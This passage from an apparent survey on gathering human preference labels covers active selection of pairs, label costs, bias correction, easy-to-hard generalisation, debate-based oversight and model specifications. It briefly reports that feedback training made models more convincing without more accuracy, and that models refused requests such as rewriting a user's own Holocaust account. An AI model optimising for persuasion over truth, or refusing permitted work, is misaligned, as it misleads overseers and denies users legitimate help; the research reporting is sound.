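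*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) sends human annotators the pairs that a model has probably mislabelled. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The method ranks the pairs by the reward model's margin in favour of GPT-4o's choice. It accepts the labels with wide positive margins, reverses those with the most negative margins, and sends annotators pairs whose margins are low but less extreme. The next reward model learns from the accepted labels and the human ones, with each human label counted four times, and the process repeats.

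On HH-RLHF, this raised the reward model's accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs (about 9,700). On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. The table shows how often models trained with DPO on the resulting labels beat the SFT model.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
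| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels for all pairs, after reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels for all pairs | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The "human" labels in this experiment are the datasets' original labels, revised using a reward model. The researchers trained the model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that contradicted the model's predictions, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They did this because both datasets contain many errors, and training on the revised labels produced better policies. But the procedure also overrules judges who held a minority view, and it makes the labels easier for another reward model to learn. Real judges would be less predictable, so 6% is probably too optimistic.

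*COACT* has a model write eight solutions to each maths or physics problem. It treats the solution with the most common final answer as preferred and the one with the least common answer as rejected. In each round, an "oracle" checks 300 of these pairs. Half are those where the eight solutions agreed least, and the rest are those where the solutions agreed but the problem was unlike any the model had already solved correctly. The model then trains on the checked pairs, the remaining pairs on which its solutions agreed, and new problems it writes itself.

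After four rounds, Llama 3 8B solved 43.6% of GSM8K problems, compared with 34.6% when the 300 pairs were random and 39.4% with the best rival rule. The oracle's labels made up roughly a sixth to a third of the training data. None of the labels came from humans, because the oracle was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers. The improvement came from adding the model's own labels and problems, not from sending the oracle better pairs. When the model trained only on the pairs the oracle had checked, it scored 36.4% on GSM8K, below the best rival, and 11.95% on the harder MATH benchmark, compared with 12.07% for random pairs.

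These methods mostly send people pairs that the model has labeled wrongly. Among CoAct's confident but unusual cases, 83% to 87% of the model's labels were wrong. CoAct's problems all have a correct answer, so none of the pairs were contested. RLTHF looks for labels that conflict with a learned pattern, but it also reversed the human labels that didn't fit, which removed much of the evidence of real disagreement. The Ai2 router may have sent people some contested pairs, since safety is a common source of disagreement in MultiPref, but Miranda describes the pairs by their prompts, not by how people voted. Asking one person about a contested pair would only replace the model's guess with one side's vote.

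Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) divide the work in the same way, but without people. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, they pass the comparisons a reward model is uncertain about to a more expensive LLM judge. This may be enough to correct errors, but a developer can't use it to find out what people want when they disagree.

### What a label costs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues put the price of one human judgment on a preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70, for ten seconds to five minutes of work. At those prices, 10,000 labels cost $1,000 to $7,000.

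Most other published prices are for simpler tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a human label cost $0.083 and a GPT-5.2 label $0.001. The advertised price can understate the real cost because some labels are unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid crowdworkers $0.41 per example to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several, but discarded so much of the work that each usable example cost $0.93. Carefully recruited students cost $0.69.

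Model prices vary far more. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) estimates a range from $0.00002 to $0.28 per label. The most expensive models cost about as much as people. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts GPT-5.2 Pro at about $0.36 per example, and three crowdworkers together at £0.41.

The same paper gives no price for expert labels but describes them as costly and hard to obtain in large numbers. As a rough estimate, an expert who earns $100 an hour and spends five minutes on a pair costs about $8, the price of around 20 crowd labels at $0.41 each. The expert can still be better value. If crowd workers pick the safe green-bean recipe 55% of the time, a majority vote of about 20 is right only two times in three, while the expert is right almost every time.

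Some labels are free. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, but nothing stops the user from clicking at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer in a share μ of cases, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

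With μ at 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, compared with 54% for a user with η at 0.2, so about a hundred choices are enough to tell them apart. But a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would also look careless. Free labels may also reward flattery, as Chatbot Arena's votes tend to do.

### Matching the budget to its purpose

The best use of 10,000 human labels depends on what they are for.

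| Purpose | A reasonable plan | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a policy | 9,500 pairs with a wide quality gap, one judge each; 500 random pairs | Good for chat with models of up to about eight billion parameters |
| Training a reward model | 9,500 varied pairs, one judge each; 500 random pairs | Moderate for variety, weak for using one judge |
| Learning how opinion is divided | 200 pairs, 40 judges each, plus ten repeated questions per pair | Strong in theory, little tested on preference data |
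| Building a test set | Many pairs with one judge, or a few hundred with 20 or more | Moderate, but the best plan depends on the measure |

In experiments by Wibisono and colleagues and in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, policies trained on small sets of pairs with wide quality gaps often matched or beat those trained on much larger sets. These experiments mostly used labels from models, so they are better evidence about which pairs to choose than about how many people should judge each one. They also suggest that a developer may not need human labels for the clearest pairs, since pairing an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model works well. Most of the budget could then go to pairs where the developer cares about the stance the model takes. Those pairs need more than one judge, because DPO can turn a modest majority among judges into a stance the model takes almost every time.

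The experiments with D-optimal selection support choosing a varied set of comparisons for a reward model, and studies of other kinds of model also favor variety. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found that search models ranked results better when a fixed number of labels covered more queries. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) concluded that variety of problems mattered more than the number of labels for reward models that check each step of a solution. Neither paper compared one vote per pair with several votes on the same pair, so the best evidence on that question still comes from image classifiers.

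Measuring opinion takes many votes on each of a few questions. With five judges, the standard error of an evenly divided vote is 22 percentage points, and with 40 it is 8. The ten repeated questions per pair are too few to classify individual pairs, but pooled by topic they show where people hold firm views. The judges must also resemble the population whose opinion the developer wants to know, because adding votes does not correct for unrepresentative judges.

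For test sets, the right number of judges varies widely. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models, one made worse by randomly changing 30% of its ratings, to find the smallest budget needed to detect the difference reliably.

| Test items | Comparing majority labels | Comparing the spread of ratings |
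|---|---|---|
| 350 chatbot conversations, rated for safety | 5,000 labels, 40 per item | 1,000 labels, 100 per item |
| Social media comments, rated for toxicity | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 20 per item |

The simulation took into account that the same people rate many items. For majority labels on the toxicity data, ignoring this made 500 labels look sufficient when the fuller simulation required 2,500. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that up to 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were more stable when raters judged n documents once than when they judged n/2 documents twice. A developer who only wants to know which model is better should probably start with many items, while one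 who wants to know whether a model reflects the range of human opinion needs many raters per item.

A small pilot can help to set the number. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, has people rate 30 drawings and measures the correlation ρ between two raters. The number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.75 is then

k = 3(1 − ρ)/ρ, rounded up.

A correlation of 0.39 requires five raters, and one of 0.2 requires twelve. The formula shows when the average rating is stable, but raters can still disagree when it is. For example, an average of 3 out of 5 can be very stable when half the raters give 1 and half give 5.

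### Keeping a random sample

The first two plans in the table set aside 500 labels for random pairs, because a selected set can't show how common anything is in the whole dataset. If a developer sends people only the pairs on which two LLM judges disagree, people will probably disagree about many of them too, but the developer will learn little about the pairs on which the judges agreed.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a random sample to correct a model's labels. For each item, the corrected value is

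g + (S/π)(Y − g),

where g is the model's label, Y is the human label, S is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the item went to a person. On average, the corrected values match what people would have said, however biased the model is.

Suppose an LLM judge labels 100,000 pairs and prefers the longer answer in 60% of them. People label a random 1,000 of these and choose the longer answer eight points less often than the judge did on the same pairs. The corrected estimate for the whole dataset is then 52%. If people and the judge disagreed on a fifth of the sample, the estimate's standard error is 1.4 points.

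In tests on three sets of social science texts, Wang and Li found that the correction worked better when they kept the model's probabilities instead of just its top choice. In the simplest version of the method, this reduced the error by 3% to 21%, depending on the model and dataset. A developer using LLM judges should therefore store "70% for the first answer" rather than only "first answer". The correction can't remove mistakes that the human annotators make, such as a shared belief that boiling is enough for green beans.

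A developer can send people a sample weighted toward difficult pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of selection and the developer records that chance. Always taking the 500 most uncertain pairs breaks this condition, because the other pairs have no chance. It would also miss pairs that the model gets confidently wrong, like the green beans. If such pairs make up 2% of the dataset, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of them.

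## Who should judge the hard cases, and how can the judgments be checked?

A comparison can be hard to judge for two reasons. The green-bean pair has a right answer, but a judge who knows nothing about botulism can't recognize it. The pair about the dying father may have no answer that all informed and thoughtful people would accept. A developer can get better labels for the green-bean pair by finding a more skilled judge, or by giving an ordinary judge more time, evidence or help. On the pair about the father, a more skilled judge may just argue better for one side. Someone still has to decide what the model should do, and the people who disagree need a reason to accept the decision.

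Some cases fall in between. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) lists several things that can make a question hard. One is that people with similar expertise agree that the question has an answer but disagree about what it is, as two doctors might when they read the same scan.

If judges can't see which answer is right in the first kind of case, training rewards whichever answer convinces them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

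### Learning from easy cases

One way round the problem is to have people label only the cases they can judge, and hope that the model applies what it learns to the rest. Hase and colleagues tested this on questions that ranged from third-grade science to college physics, using models with up to 70 billion parameters. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

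supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, hard examples or none. Suppose a model gets 50% of college questions right without training, 60% after training on college questions and 58% after training on high-school questions. The easy data then recovers 80% of the gap. In the experiments, easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of it.

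In many of these tests, "training" meant putting about ten solved examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, which would explain why the examples' difficulty mattered so little. If so, easy examples won't help much when the model lacks the knowledge.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to reward models. They used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and took human supervision only from levels 1 to 3. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier than writing one, so a checker trained on easy problems might still work on hard ones. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of the test problems when such a checker helped choose among 1,024 attempts, compared with at most 46.0% for a plain vote among 256 attempts. A seven-billion-parameter model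 trained by reinforcement learning with a checker reached 34.0%, slightly better than a model that had imitated solutions from all five levels. These scores combine easy and hard problems, so they don't show how much of the gain was on the hard ones.

More recent tests have been less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, defined difficulty by what language models get wrong. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and fitted a formula much like Bradley-Terry, except that the contest is between a model with ability θ and a question with difficulty β:

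P(correct) = σ(θ − β).

They sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the gap in difficulty grew, and it sometimes left a model less accurate than it was without training. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions but not with the harder half.

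These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues found that school grade, question length and other human measures of difficulty had little to do with how hard questions were for models. The "hard" questions in the 2024 tests therefore probably included many that were easy for a model. The human definition of difficulty is better suited to a developer who is short of expert judges, because that developer needs help with questions that are hard for people. But the newer results suggest that easy training data will help least with questions that are hard for both people and models. Some of the ten groups were also tiny, with about 76 questions each on one benchmark, which gave the models very little to learn from.

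Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with preference data in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained a small reward model on one dataset's original labels, used it to label more pairs from that dataset, and trained a larger model on those new labels. The larger model could outperform the small one on new pairs from the same dataset, but it often lost much of that advantage on other datasets. For example, among Qwen models trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the advantage fell from 1.5 points on that data to 0.5 on another harmlessness dataset.

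A penalty for changing the model's internal representations gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one model trained this way on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Because the datasets had different annotators, some drops like this may reflect conflicting preferences between annotators rather than a failure to generalise.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested easy-to-hard methods under three more realistic conditions, including unbalanced training data and questions that the model couldn't answer. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but no method or combination worked reliably under all three conditions.

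*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out a more basic difficulty. Success on tasks people can check only shows a developer how the model behaves on those tasks. To find out whether the training has carried over to the hard cases, someone has to judge at least some of them.

### Helping the judge

Researchers have tried to make hard cases easier to judge, usually by having another model help the judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, an early experiment, found that people who could chat with an unreliable assistant did better than either they or the assistant did alone. But in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people working with a model were less accurate than the model alone.

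In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a control condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, which could be the false one.

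| Judges and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The study arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, so the judges' first answers were no better than guesses. Debate clearly improved on those answers, but its 57.6% accuracy isn't far above chance. The percentages suggest that about 90 people judged the debates, which would give a standard error of about five points. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

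A critic may be enough without a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with each solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, was 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with only the solver's defence. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement did not measurably improve the score.

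Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding is plausible. A critic of the green-bean recipe might write that botulism spores survive boiling. This helps a judge who looks it up, but a judge who trusts critics without checking would also believe a critic who called the safe recipe dangerous.

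In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how well people and an AI could judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI rater with a search engine was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

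The researchers then showed people parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3% when people saw search results and quotations that the AI had selected. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict gave no reliable improvement, because people tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. With the evidence alone and a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

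### How selection can expose a judge's bias

LLM judges can also be biased in ways that cancel out in a random sample but not in a selected one. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, explain how this happens. For a comparison z, let q(z) be the probability that the LLM judge prefers the first answer, p(z) the probability that a person does, and X(z) the difference between the two answers' features. The judge's errors distort the reward model through

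b = average of ( q(z) − p(z) ) · X(z).

If b is zero, the errors cancel out, and with enough labels the reward model learns what people want.

Suppose the first answer is always 100 words longer, so X is 1 in every pair. The judge prefers the longer answer 10 percentage points more often than people do when users ask for advice, and 10 points less often when they ask about facts. In a random sample with equal numbers of each, b is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0. An active-learning rule then scores the requests for advice as more informative and takes 80% of its pairs from them. Now b is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, and the reward model learns to reward length more than people do. A developer who had compared the judge with people on a random sample would have found no overall difference in how often they prefer the longer answer.

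The paper's remedy, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), estimates the judge's bias and people's preferences together. It assumes that the judge prefers the first answer with probability σ(θ · X + a · W). Here θ is the human reward, W describes the features that the judge may overrate or underrate, and a holds the size of each bias. The method also needs some human labels, which depend on θ alone. If θ and a are single numbers, a set of comparisons provides

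effective information = A − C²/D,

where A is the apparent information about θ, D is the information about a, and C measures how much the two overlap. A set with A = 10, C = 6 and D = 5 looks more informative than one with A = 8, C = 1 and D = 5. But its effective information is only 2.8, compared with 7.8, because much of what its labels seem to reveal about people could equally be the judge's bias. NAOD chooses comparisons by effective information, with more weight on the parts of θ that affect the policy's answers most.

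Du and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes with 17 LLM judges. Each test used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 labels from a judge. In the table, regret is the gap between the resulting policy and the best one, as scored by a reward model fitted to separate human votes.

| How the method chose comparisons | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
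| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| NAOD without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

The bias adjustment reduced regret by 29%. Choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random, and also worse than collecting no new labels. But NAOD predicted people's choices only 0.05 percentage points better than random selection did, so the large differences in regret may matter little in practice.

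The method also needs an estimate of the judge's biases. In the Chatbot Arena tests, this estimate came from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, many more than the new labels the method was choosing. In simulations with too little of this earlier data, the version without the adjustment did better. The theory also assumes that people share a single reward, so if they are divided, a judge that sides with the minority looks biased.

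### Writing rules for contested cases

When people are divided, a developer can write rules into a model specification, or constitution, and ask judges to apply them instead of their own preferences. One possible rule for the case of the dying father is that the model should explain both options and leave the choice to his daughter. Judges who disagree about what she should do could still agree that such an answer is better than one that pushes her either way.

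This works only if it is clear how the rule applies. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that conflicts and gaps in such documents leave annotators considerable discretion in ranking answers.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for these conflicts systematically. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph without caveats telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed a value) to 6 (strongly favoured it).

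Of 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

They examined five OpenAI models that shared one published specification, to see what the disagreement revealed about the rules. Three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether each answer complied.

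| Result | Random requests | Requests with high disagreement among the five |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails or is unclear | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five fail or are unclear | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The second row is weak evidence of a problem with the rules, because when models give very different answers, it is more likely that at least one breaks a rule. The third row is stronger evidence, because varied answers should also make it more likely that at least one complies. If all five fail in different ways, complying may be impossible.

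The researchers read examples and found several kinds of problem. Some principles conflicted. For example, answering a risky request that might have a legitimate purpose could break a safety rule, while refusing it could break the rule to assume good intentions. Other rules were too coarse to rank acceptable answers. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain homemade firearms, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges rated all the answers as compliant, so a developer would need a further rule to choose between them.

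Even when the models agreed, they weren't necessarily following the rules. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Refusing fits the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy but conflicts with a principle that models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

The LLM judges also interpreted the rules differently, and any two agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. One judge accepted the refusal as being in the user's interest, but another objected that the specification lets users have their own material transformed. Judges given a written rule can therefore end up disagreeing about what the rule means instead of what is best. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to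 find where a specification needs clearer definitions or more examples, but someone still has to choose between the interpretations.

### Asking the public

Developers usually make that choice themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public instead. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The researchers selected proposals with broad support across the groups, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it.

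About half of the public's principles overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. A model trained on the public's principles did about as well on language and maths as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

However, the method mostly left out the most contested questions. For example, voters were split over whether a model should put the common good or individual liberty first, so neither principle made it into the constitution. This kind of vote can identify rules that most people support, but the model still has to respond to the dying man's daughter. Asking which answers each camp could accept, as the Malaysian study did, may help more.

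### Checking the judgments

A single accuracy figure can hide poor judgment on hard cases. Suppose 90% of test pairs are clear-cut and 10% are hard but have a right answer. One reward model ranks 95% of the clear-cut pairs and 55% of the hard ones correctly, and a second ranks 93% of the clear-cut pairs and 73% of the hard ones correctly. Both have an overall accuracy of 91%, but the first does little better than chance on the hard pairs. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) therefore tests reward models on separate easy and hard sets. Scores were generally lower on the hard set, which required finer distinctions, but scores for harmlessness and coherence held up well.

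For contested pairs, which need a different measure, developers can compare the predicted share of votes with the real share. A distributional reward model makes this easier. If 60% of people would break the news gently to the dying father, a reward model that predicts 99% has picked the majority's answer but greatly overestimated its support.

For cases with a right answer, experts should check a random sample of the labels, including those that nobody doubted. In the fact-checking experiment, people saw only the sentences the AI was unsure about. The published figures imply that about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in sentences that people never saw. If experts audit 300 confident labels and find 15 errors, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. At about $8 per label, the audit would cost about $2,400. The experts should decide before they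 see the AI's verdict, since Jain and colleagues found that verdicts can mislead people.

For contested cases, developers should keep a record of each judge's vote and reasons, the rule that settled the label, and who chose that rule. Judges should vote before they discuss the case. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges deliberate, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. A record made only after discussion would have lost many of the correct votes. A full record also makes a rule easier to change. If a developer later decides that the model should give the daughter a recommendation, the developer can find the labels that relied on the old rule and read the arguments of the judges who opposed it.
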